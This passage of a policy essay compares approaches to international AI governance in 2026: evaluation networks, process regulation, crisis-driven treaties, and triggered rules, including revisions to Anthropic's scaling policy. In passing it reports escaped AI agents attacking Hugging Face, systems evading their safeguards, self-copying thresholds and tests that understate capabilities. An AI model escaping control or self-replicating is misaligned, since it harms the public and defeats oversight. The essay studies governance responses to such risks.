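The network's first guidance, completed in July 2026, tries to prevent this. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance advises evaluators to decide exactly what they want to learn, keep settings and scoring comparable, keep proper logs, and put enough effort into drawing out a model's abilities that the test does not understate them. Monitoring can begin within months, but countries have been slower to agree on how to do it.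 The guidance took 20 months from the network's founding, and NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026) covers only automated evaluation of large language models. Further guidance, with particular attention to agents, is still to come, although escaped agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

States also use the network to pursue their own interests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote in February that CAISI would keep advocating for good measurement and "U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

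The network also cannot make a developer hand over a model. In 2026 the White House asked American companies not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed its request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* described the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. The episode is also a warning about arrangements that need few signatures, because one other government's request interrupted Britain's work even though Britain coordinates the network and has one of its leading institutes. A treaty guaranteeing access would take far longer to conclude,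 but a government that made such a request would then be breaking a commitment.

Chinese officials and researchers have proposed a wider system. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) led a study, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, with contributors from several other countries. To address the pacing problem, the study proposes a cross-border monitoring network within a framework such as the United Nations. Participants would share information about new capabilities and safety incidents and publish regular joint tests. Its models include the World Health Organization's system for reporting outbreaks and the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

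Xi Jinping made a similar request in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, calling for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China's ambassador to the United Nations had already asked for risk warning and response mechanisms in 2023, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. Both the speech and the study favour the complementary version, since Xi listed laws alongside monitoring, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also want states to be able to jointly suspend hazardous research in an emergency.

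Statements like these are easy to make, and MIRI compiled its list to show that China is willing to cooperate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) was more cautious about CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western institutes. It judged that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and that China's leaders prioritized innovation and growth. China has meanwhile formed its own group of states, the World AI Cooperation Organization. DW reported in July 2026 that its signatories included Russia, Brazil and 22 Asian and African countries. The two countries with most of the world's AI computing power therefore belong to separate groups, and their incident hotline covers only part of what a shared warning system would.

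In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, among them Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asked for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents and set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks. The signatories considered voluntary commitments inadequate, a month after six large companies had signed an accord with the White House with no formal means of enforcement, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign, and he regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. He may be right, but an incident registry would help find engineering failures too.

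### The evidence that developers hold

Casper and colleagues argue that governments that demand too much evidence before acting will struggle to get any, because the companies they might regulate hold much of the information governments need.

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that led to it. Nobody was harmed, and Microsoft had an obvious reason to move on, but other developers lost a chance to learn from the episode.

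Companies can also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that if an engineer describes a possible design fault in an email, an opposing lawyer may use it in court. A company that follows such advice will have less to disclose when a regulator asks. This seems a more serious problem than secrecy for the version of the case that waits for evidence before regulating, because a later law can force a company to open its files but cannot recover a warning that nobody wrote down.

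Some evidence is missing simply because it is hard to collect. Researchers can measure whether a model makes openly prejudiced remarks more easily than they can measure its subtler associations or its effects on a society. A record without accidents can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

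Casper and colleagues also accuse some industries of using demands for proof to delay regulation. Companies did this in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. To make the point, they print three unattributed appeals for better evidence and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from 1965 testimony on tobacco, one from a 1990 paper on climate, and one from the congressional letter against SB 1047.

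The strong resemblance doesn't prove insincerity, because someone who rightly opposed a rule based on a false alarm would use much the same words. A better test is whether the person asking for evidence supports measures that would produce it.

Casper and colleagues base their case for such measures on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly.

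They list 15 process measures. Developers would register frontier models with the government, assess their risks, let outsiders do the same, document their computing power and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers would have legal protection, and courts could compare a company's documentation with that of its competitors. By their count, the European Union had adopted most of the 15 at least in part as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

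A badly chosen threshold also does less harm in a process rule than in a ban. If a government bans models above some level of training computation, a threshold set too low may outlaw harmless products, whereas requiring developers to register those models would only give a few companies some unnecessary paperwork.

### How defenders answer

The best-known target of the criticism is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other scholars. Casper and colleagues found its proposals too vague to carry out and objected that it did not mention five authors' industry affiliations. Bommasani's group added a general notice about unlisted affiliations in October 2024, and its later work lists several of those affiliations.

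The article required less proof than its critics sometimes suggest. It required strong evidence of risk to justify "highly committal policy", which hardly describes a duty to report incidents. Bommasani was then a lead writer of the California report, which recommends several of the measures that Casper and colleagues had listed four months earlier. Casper's group thanks Bommasani for discussions, so the two camps were never far apart. The defenders have mostly agreed with the criticism about rules that produce evidence.

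Companies may still complain about the burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding items on the list, such as risk assessments. To the worry that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation later, they answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how regulating on evidence is supposed to work. That answer is fair, but a frightening report can persuade people even if it is wrong, so governments would also need staff who can judge what they receive.

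Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton give a more principled defence of waiting in *AI Snake Oil*. They argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate against, and that governments should not act on speculative numbers. This is a good reason to distrust a treaty that rests on a figure such as 10%, but it is equally a reason to distrust assurances that the risk is low. The argument also has little force against a duty to report incidents, which would be useful at almost any probability.

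Casado's condition, that policymakers understand marginal risk before making any rule, is harder to meet than it sounds. Bommasani and colleagues also want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which is sensible for a model that already exists. But Casper and colleagues point out that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative, so requiring that understanding before any rule means, in practice, waiting until harm occurs.

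The argument for waiting for evidence therefore holds only for substantive rules, and only when the danger develops slowly or the damage can be repaired. Even then, someone has to recognize when there is enough evidence to regulate. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, dismissed rules on AI discrimination because there had not been "massive evidence" of a problem, yet the international scientific review that the California report relies on lists bias among the harms that are already well established.

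The complementary version of the case is stronger, but it gives up some of the speed that made monitoring attractive. Voluntary tests can begin within months and stop just as suddenly. Disclosure duties are more dependable, but a government has to adopt and enforce them. They may attract support that other rules do not. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, yet in October 2026 his AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, as The Business Times noted.

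Neither version settles how much evidence a substantive rule should require. UK AISI reports that France's AI evaluation institute has advised testers with limited resources to establish first what decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. Governments could follow the same advice. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out that the model needed them, but a legislator who had not decided in advance what to look for could have read the same result as a lack of proof that they were needed.

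## The case for concluding agreements after a crisis

Governments can ignore a danger even after monitoring detects it. People who expect governments to act only after a disaster think the useful work now is to prepare for the negotiations that will follow.

Leicht (2025), in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that AI agreements will have to wait for political incentives to change, however well they are designed. Leicht's example is the naval arms race that continued after the First World War. For years, neither good arguments nor enormous expense could stop it. By 1922 Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships, so they signed the Washington Naval Treaty and the race halted for a while.

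### Why states may not agree beforehand

According to Leicht, no leading AI power has a reason to propose terms that the others could accept. The United States can regulate its own companies at any time and wants little from other countries on AI. A Chinese proposal would scare off any country that depends on American chips and models. Both powers would also have to expose secrets to inspectors. Countries such as Britain, which started the AI safety summits, have little leverage over either.

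Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht's main evidence is an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split the European Union's members between tiers, but it apparently met little diplomatic resistance. A government that considered AI vital to its security would have fought over its tier. This evidence is suggestive, although a government may have other reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

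Even if governments agreed today, they might change their minds before a treaty was ready. The EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation. Then AI became a political issue, and ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had negotiated the early compromises. The politicians had different priorities and little reason to respect those compromises, and the law almost failed. Leicht expects the same in any global negotiation that starts with deepfakes and ends with weapons. But the AI Act did pass, so a change of priorities can delay and distort a negotiation without making it fail.

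### Narrow agreements with drafts kept ready

Leicht favors preparing for narrow agreements that respond to particular events, such as a cyberattack or engineered pathogen that threatens many states at once. Other possible triggers are the spread of powerful AI to rogue groups, an arms race that becomes too expensive for the countries leading it, and mass migration caused by economic disruption. Leicht expects many small opportunities for agreement rather than one large one, with heads of government settling the terms at hurried summits. Many dangers would never be covered by an agreement.

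Researchers can draft agreements for these summits in advance. Leicht wants the drafts to be short and modular, so that leaders can adopt one provision without accepting the rest. They would look less impressive than a complete treaty, but leaders could use them in a late-night crisis meeting. Likely mediators, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, also need to understand AI before the meeting starts.

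Under this plan, the drafts supply P, and W is the time between the first disaster and a second, perhaps worse one. The plan fails if the first disaster is unrecoverable or the second follows quickly.

Leicht also warns that agreements made in a crisis can be terrible. At Versailles in 1919, leaders sidelined their experts because the public wanted to punish Germany, and Leicht says the resulting treaty contributed to the collapse of German democracy and the atrocities that followed. Leaders could make a similar mistake after an AI-assisted attack if they are more interested in punishing the country they blame than in preventing another attack.

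The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is closer to what Leicht hopes for. It dealt with one risk from one country, China and Russia supported it alongside the United States, and Iran mostly complied. But it did not last, because the United States withdrew in 2018. Leicht takes this as a reason to prepare reactive agreements well.

However, the Iran deal fits the argument awkwardly because the parties concluded it before Iran had a bomb. Leicht calls it reactive because everyone had long understood what nuclear weapons could do. If that understanding is enough, states may be able to agree on AI before a catastrophe, once they are as sure of the danger as they were with nuclear weapons. Better detection could help them become sure.

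### What earlier crises produced

In March 2026, the London policy institute Chatham House published a longer version of the argument, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026). It attributes the deadlock to rivalry between the US and China, weak international institutions, disagreement over basic facts, and the wealth of AI companies. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. Much of this diagnosis resembles Leicht's, whose work the paper cites, so it is not really independent support. The paper's main addition is a study of past crises.

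The 2007–08 financial crisis wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets and hit the banks of all the major economies at once. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed in September 2008. The following April, the G20 governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. In December 2010 a committee of banking supervisors published Basel III, standards that require banks to hold more capital against losses. Most major financial centres follow them, including those of the United States, China and the EU.

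Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this success to four conditions. The harm was similar for every major power, experts understood how it spread, institutions already existed, and emergency powers let a few officials act quickly. They also acknowledge that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

The timing of Basel III is less encouraging for AI. The standards only began to take effect in January 2013, more than four years after Lehman collapsed, even though supervisors had already written two earlier versions and did not need a treaty. An agreement reached quickly after a crisis can still take years to become binding. An AI rule on the same timetable would not yet be in force if a second disaster came within four years of the first.

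In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computer files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and estimates of the worldwide cost reach about $8 billion. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but Wilkinson and colleagues concede that the attack led to very little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

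They do credit WannaCry with clarifying that states should not attack hospitals and other critical infrastructure. But a UN expert group had developed the relevant norms by 2015, so the attack at most strengthened norms that states already had. The attack also shows that preparation doesn't help if people don't act on it. Microsoft had released a fix for the vulnerability in March 2017, two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. Similarly, a treaty drafted in advance would not help unless states adopted it.

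These cases show that a crisis can lead to rules, but not how often it does. Wilkinson and colleagues worked out their conditions for success from crises whose outcomes they already knew, which makes it easy to explain any later failure by pointing to a missing condition. They count the nuclear safety agreements that followed Chernobyl as a success, while COVID-19, their third case, was far deadlier but produced little lasting cooperation.

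### What Chatham House would prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and do not want a crisis to happen. They recommend drafting treaty texts in advance, with fixed core duties, separable provisions and enforcement through existing bodies. They cite as a precedent an American-led draft amendment on HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases, which was ready years before states adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. This is good evidence that drafting early saves time, but it does little to show that states need a crisis to reach agreement, since no sudden disaster forced them to adopt the amendment.

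The proposal for ready-made treaties has a more serious problem. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to align on the main obligations, and roughly on compliance, while the text is still a first draft, but they also think states are deadlocked on these matters. If governments can settle them in advance, an early treaty may be less hopeless than the paper suggests. Otherwise, the only texts ready will be those written by outside experts, as in Leicht's version, and leaders will still have to do the hardest bargaining during the crisis.

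The other recommendations depend less on agreement between rivals. Governments would give their AI institutes a formal role in responding to emergencies and enough money to do it, whereas most institutes now test and advise. Teams from allied institutes would help diagnose an incident and limit its spread. National authorities would have emergency powers to demand data from companies and temporarily restrict AI systems, subject to judicial scrutiny. The institutes would also need more dependable access to models than Britain's institute had in 2026.

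Wilkinson and colleagues want back-channels so that officials and technical experts can talk privately when a public negotiation might fail. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis for this purpose. They also want joint investigations into what caused an incident, because governments that dispute the cause are unlikely to agree on a remedy. Developers would build in ways to shut their systems down.

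### How governments responded to the alarms of 2026

Events in 2026 partly test the theory. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, and in September a post by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction, drew 153 million views in 36 hours, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Neither was a catastrophe, so they can show how governments react to a near miss but not how they would react to mass deaths.

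The United States and China acted fairly quickly. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, The Straits Times). Within a week, both governments had agreed to set up an incident channel and a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as the White House put it (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

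The July attack probably helped, but it was not the only cause. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Trump and Xi had already agreed to start a dialogue in May, when officials were worried about hackers obtaining powerful models. The incident channel seems to have been added to that plan in response to the later alarms.

That channel still needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most the relationship allows.

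In November Trump and Xi went somewhat further, agreeing that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. But in the same week as the Trump-Xi agreement, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow any global regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

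Wider efforts produced mostly requests. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call led by Finland and Norway cited AI systems that had recently escaped their safeguards, but was not binding and left the thresholds for international action to later negotiations. At the Security Council, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked for international safety standards, while the White House adviser Michael Kratsios urged governments to build their own expertise instead, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). At a summit in Barbados in November, Guterres called for a framework but asked states only to "begin discussions".

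President Macron of France proposed a more forceful measure in a video message to the Barbados meeting. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets, and said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. If large markets adopted that condition, it could affect American companies without Washington's consent. In October, however, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considered the existing AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

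This record fits Leicht's prediction of narrow deals between rivals fairly well. It also suggests that incentives are a bigger obstacle to agreement than ignorance, because governments pay much more attention to AI than they did when Leicht wrote in 2025, yet the American position on global rules has hardly moved.

The record is less informative about the Chatham House theory, because the incidents did not meet its conditions. The damage was small and did not fall equally on the major powers. Supporters can reasonably say that a real crisis would have more effect. But Leicht also observed that the policy world is growing used to AI progress, which makes a "wake-up call" less likely to change anything. If governments get used to incidents too, the shock needed to make them act may keep getting larger.

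### Whether anyone can afford to wait

A crisis severe enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing might be the harm that an agreement should prevent. Wilkinson and colleagues include engineered pathogens and loss of control over an AI system among the possible crises. Leicht lists the spread of superintelligence to rogue groups but not its initial creation, and so assumes that whoever builds it first can control it. If that assumption is wrong, governments may have no later summit at which to present a draft agreement. Agreements made after a crisis suit limited harms that are likely to recur, such as cyberattacks, much better than irreversible ones.

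In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall (2026), who both served on the UN's AI advisory body, argue that if the world builds serious institutions only after the first AI crisis, "we will already have failed". They propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain shared evidence, support common testing standards and incident reporting, and give governments a trusted place to exchange warnings. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for the United States or China.

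The coalition would begin without the two countries that dominate AI computing, so it could do little to restrain frontier development. But it could give governments an experienced institution to empower in a crisis, and Wilkinson and colleagues consider having one essential. The two proposals therefore differ mainly over whether states will build such an institution while the danger still seems distant.

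In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD chief of staff is more hopeful about this, noting that governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. This example shows that governments can act quickly after a shock, which Leicht would not dispute. The article also cites the Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. That example is more useful to Chesterman and Hall because money laundering was a persistent problem rather than a sudden disaster.

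## The case for rules triggered by detection

An international AI agency set up before a crisis would still need to know when to act and what it may do. Supporters of triggered rules want governments to settle this in advance by agreeing on what to measure, which result counts as an alarm and which duties follow. An alarm would then bring those duties into force without a new negotiation. On this view, governments do not have to choose between making rules and detecting dangers.

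States consent to a trigger in advance, whereas a draft treaty kept ready for a crisis still needs their consent when the crisis comes. Nearly all the work that would take up the response time R is therefore done beforehand, and only the time for checking the alarm remains. A trigger is also easier for sceptics to accept than an immediate halt, since a government that doubts AI will become dangerous can sign expecting that the duties will never begin. But the bargain is uneven, because the country with the most capable models will probably reach a threshold first, and the United States has good reason to think it is that country.

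### Framework conventions and protocols

A framework convention is the loosest version of the idea. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, explain how one might work for AI. The parent treaty would set general duties and create a regular conference to negotiate detailed protocols. A protocol on model evaluation, for example, could set a threshold and the consequences of crossing it.

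Villalobos and Maas fear that without such a convention the world will end up with two rival treaties. The United States and its allies might write one about model safety, while China and countries that feel excluded write another that stresses sharing AI's benefits. Vague shared duties could keep both groups in one system until they know enough to agree on details. A detailed treaty written in haste could lock in the wrong rules for decades.

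States may stop after the parent treaty, leaving conferences and officials but little to enforce. Governments may treat the treaty's vague minimum as all they have to do. Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework because they are deadlocked, so the same deadlock will probably hold up the protocols. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after the convention. For the two main protocols on biodiversity, the gaps were 10 and 21 years. The ozone treaties are the encouraging exception, as the protocol entered into force only four months after the convention.

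The Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024. Villalobos and Maas point out that it makes exceptions for private actors, national security and work done before a model's deployment, which are the areas a trigger for frontier models would most need to cover.

They suggest several ways to keep the parent treaty from being an empty shell. It could be a hybrid, with detailed and verifiable duties wherever states already agree. The Basel Convention did this by regulating shipments of hazardous waste in detail and leaving liability to a later protocol. An AI convention could also list the protocols that states must negotiate, set time limits for them, and make access to markets depend on compliance. If states could not agree on full verification, they could start with a basic system and let the conference develop it without a new protocol.

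These remedies would help, but a time limit for negotiating is much weaker than a trigger, because states that miss the deadline still have no specific duty. A framework convention therefore provides a forum and some advance work, but it becomes a triggered rule only once the parties have accepted a threshold and its consequences.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, propose a similar approach for the UN, using a single framework instrument with annexes. The first annex would set up common tests for frontier models and thresholds for disclosure. They want the UN's Global Dialogue to develop the instrument over its first two annual meetings, the second of which is due in May 2027. But the Dialogue meets for only two days a year and has no new money from the UN's regular budget. It is also not a negotiating forum, so governments can discuss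 a trigger there but would have to adopt it elsewhere.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and used them to outline a treaty with an actual trigger. It works in stages:

1. Developers and cloud providers measure the computation that goes into training a model. Above a set threshold, the model comes under the treaty.
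2. Public AI safety institutes test the model during its development, at intervals they approve and with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and risk management.
3. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk, through misuse, malfunction or loss of control.
4. If they find that it does, the states that have joined the treaty must ensure that its development pauses.

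The institutes would also set and revise the computation threshold. Scholefield and colleagues give no figure. The proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000, while an American executive order under President Biden used 10²⁶. The number matters less here than in the draft treaty on superintelligence, because crossing the threshold leads to an examination, not a ban.

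The judgement about risk is harder. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. They do not explain what happens when an institute is neither convinced that the model is safe nor able to show that it is dangerous, which may well be the most common case. Their outline also sets no deadline for the institutes' decision and no procedure for lifting a pause.

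One could close the gap by putting the burden of proof on developers, as Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose and as regulators do in other high-risk industries. The American nuclear regulator, for instance, aims for a chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. But Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that today's tests cannot certify a system as safe. If the institutes applied the burden strictly, no frontier model could pass, so the conditional treaty would amount to a halt.

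Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, would instead begin with the evidence that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of what non-experts can do with a model's help, and work backwards from it to design the test. His reason is that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a beginner build a weapon. His approach seems the better basis for a trigger, because governments are more likely to act on a result they found convincing before they knew whose model it would affect. But such tests take longer and catch fewer dangers early.

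The treaty would need both the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues concede that governments may respond only to concrete harm, and therefore propose starting with compulsory incident reports, security audits and identity checks on cloud providers' customers. Governments could adopt most of these measures at home without waiting for a treaty.

### If-then commitments by developers

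AI companies have more experience with triggers than governments do. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework the same year. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, and one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations.

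Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) defended these early commitments although they were vague. It argued that mature risk management could take decades, so companies should treat safety rules like software, releasing a rough version, finding its faults and improving it. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The argument still has merit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. However, the freedom to revise commitments quickly also lets companies weaken them quickly.

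Anthropic has repeatedly revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and publishes a record of the changes. In the original version, the company promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a new danger level before the matching safeguards were ready. Some revisions added thresholds, including one in October 2024 for models that can speed up AI research, while others loosened the policy (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

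| Date | Trigger or duty that Anthropic loosened or dropped |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically, only more testing and preparation |
| October 2024 | Full assessments may be six months apart instead of three |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for the next danger level before it builds models at the current one |
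| May 2025 | Stronger security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do |

Not every change was a retreat from safety. Anthropic concluded that self-copying, at the level it first chose, did not call for the stronger safeguards, and a company should correct a threshold it set in the wrong place. The timing of the change on insiders is less reassuring, because Anthropic made it in the same month that it first applied those safeguards, to Claude Opus 4. The company's reason was that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, not from theft.

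Anthropic gave two main reasons for dropping the pause. The first was that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The second was ambiguous evidence of risk. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), models had come close to the thresholds, but in biology the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one.

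A treaty rule that bound every developer would remove the competitive reason for not pausing, but it would not resolve the ambiguity. That would be as much of a problem for the public institutes in Scholefield and colleagues' treaty as it was for Anthropic.

Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are as good. The policy requires no delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the race that people worry about most. Anthropic would "strongly consider"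 pausing in other cases, but the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision, and the board and an independent trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

An Anthropic insider defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that the company had always been free to revise its policy and had warned it might do so if others made no similar promises. The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promises when making important decisions. The two points are compatible, because Anthropic may have kept to the letter of its policy and still made similar promises from other companies harder to believe.

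If-then commitments have a mixed record. A trigger worked in May 2025, when it required safeguards that Anthropic could manage. The company withdrew its much more burdensome promise to pause before it ever had to pause.

### A worked trigger clause

A hypothetical clause illustrates what a treaty would have to specify. It uses the earlier example of AI systems that could shut down a regional power grid, where the warning time was 18 months and creating an international rule from scratch took 60 months. The parties have already agreed on a simulated grid, testing conditions and a threshold, which a model meets if it disables the grid in at least three of ten attempts without expert help. They have also passed domestic laws that allow regulators to impose the limit.

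The clock starts when a national institute records a result above the threshold.

| Step | Days allowed | Day on which it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The institute checks its records and notifies the developer and all parties | 7 | 7 |
| An institute in another country repeats the test | 30 | 37 |
| The developer and any government may object | 14 | 51 |
| A standing panel of experts rules on the objections | 7 | 58 |
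| National regulators order a temporary limit | 2 | 60 |
| The limit applies, with a review in its last 60 days | 180 | 240 |

From day 7 the developer may not release the model or publish its weights. If the second institute does not confirm the result, this freeze ends on day 37 and the false alarm has delayed the developer by 30 days. Objections can only concern how the institutes ran the test. The threshold itself can be reconsidered only at the next regular revision, not during an alarm.

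The temporary limit continues the ban on release and applies to every developer whose model reaches the same score. The companies may keep working on safeguards, and at the review the institutes repeat the test with those safeguards in place. If the model now scores below the threshold, the limit ends early. Otherwise it expires on day 240 unless the parties vote to extend it. This deadline gives them a reason to negotiate something more permanent before then.

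The limit takes effect after 60 days, compared with about 1,800 days for talks that start from nothing. In the condition, R is 60 months and P is 58, so the remaining two months fit within the warning time of 18 months. The testing periods are plausible. Anthropic plans to send certain risk reports to outside reviewers within a week of giving them to its board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Governments might well be slower. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and if the second test took that long, the limit would begin on day 107, still more than a year before the attack.

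However, states still have to spend most of the 60 months negotiating before the alarm. If talks began today and the alarm came in two years, negotiators would still have three years of work left, twice the warning time. A narrow clause might take less time than a full treaty, but it depends on early political agreement almost as much as binding rules do.

### Objections and replies

Computation thresholds go out of date. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a limit reviewed annually will let through models with up to three times the effective computation the parties intended. Scholefield and colleagues note that Miotti and Wasil would review thresholds yearly, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would revise them as often as every couple of months, which would keep the drift to about 20%. Only a technical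 body could work that fast, since every change to a law means a new political fight, as Karnofsky observes. A treaty could let the institutes tighten a threshold on their own but require the parties to vote before loosening it.

A threshold based on ability goes out of date more slowly than one based on computation, but it is harder to define. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July 2026, and admits that it has been difficult to apply. The July version is met when the overall rate of AI progress is double what it would be without much help from AI. In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). But METR compared Anthropic's pace with that of a year in which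 AI was already helping, so the two measures could give different results. A treaty with a definition like this would invite a dispute just when its rules were due to take effect.

Requiring a second test reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models. Suppose each institute wrongly flags 10% of harmless models and correctly flags 80% of dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, both will flag only 1% of harmless models, but they will miss 36% of dangerous ones instead of 20%. Their errors would probably not be independent, since they would use the same method and the same simulated grid, so the second test would prevent fewer false alarms but also add fewer misses. For irreversible dangers, it may be better to impose the limit after one positive result and use the second test to decide whether to keep it. This is easier to accept because the limit is short.

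Developers might avoid testing their models or test them badly, not necessarily on purpose. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step, although the company judged the resulting risk to be low. A weak test can make a dangerous model appear to fall below the threshold that triggers the rules. The conditional treaty partly solves this by basing the duty to test on the amount of computation used, which cloud providers can report, and by having public institutes run the most sensitive tests. A clause could also treat a refusal to give access as a positive test result.

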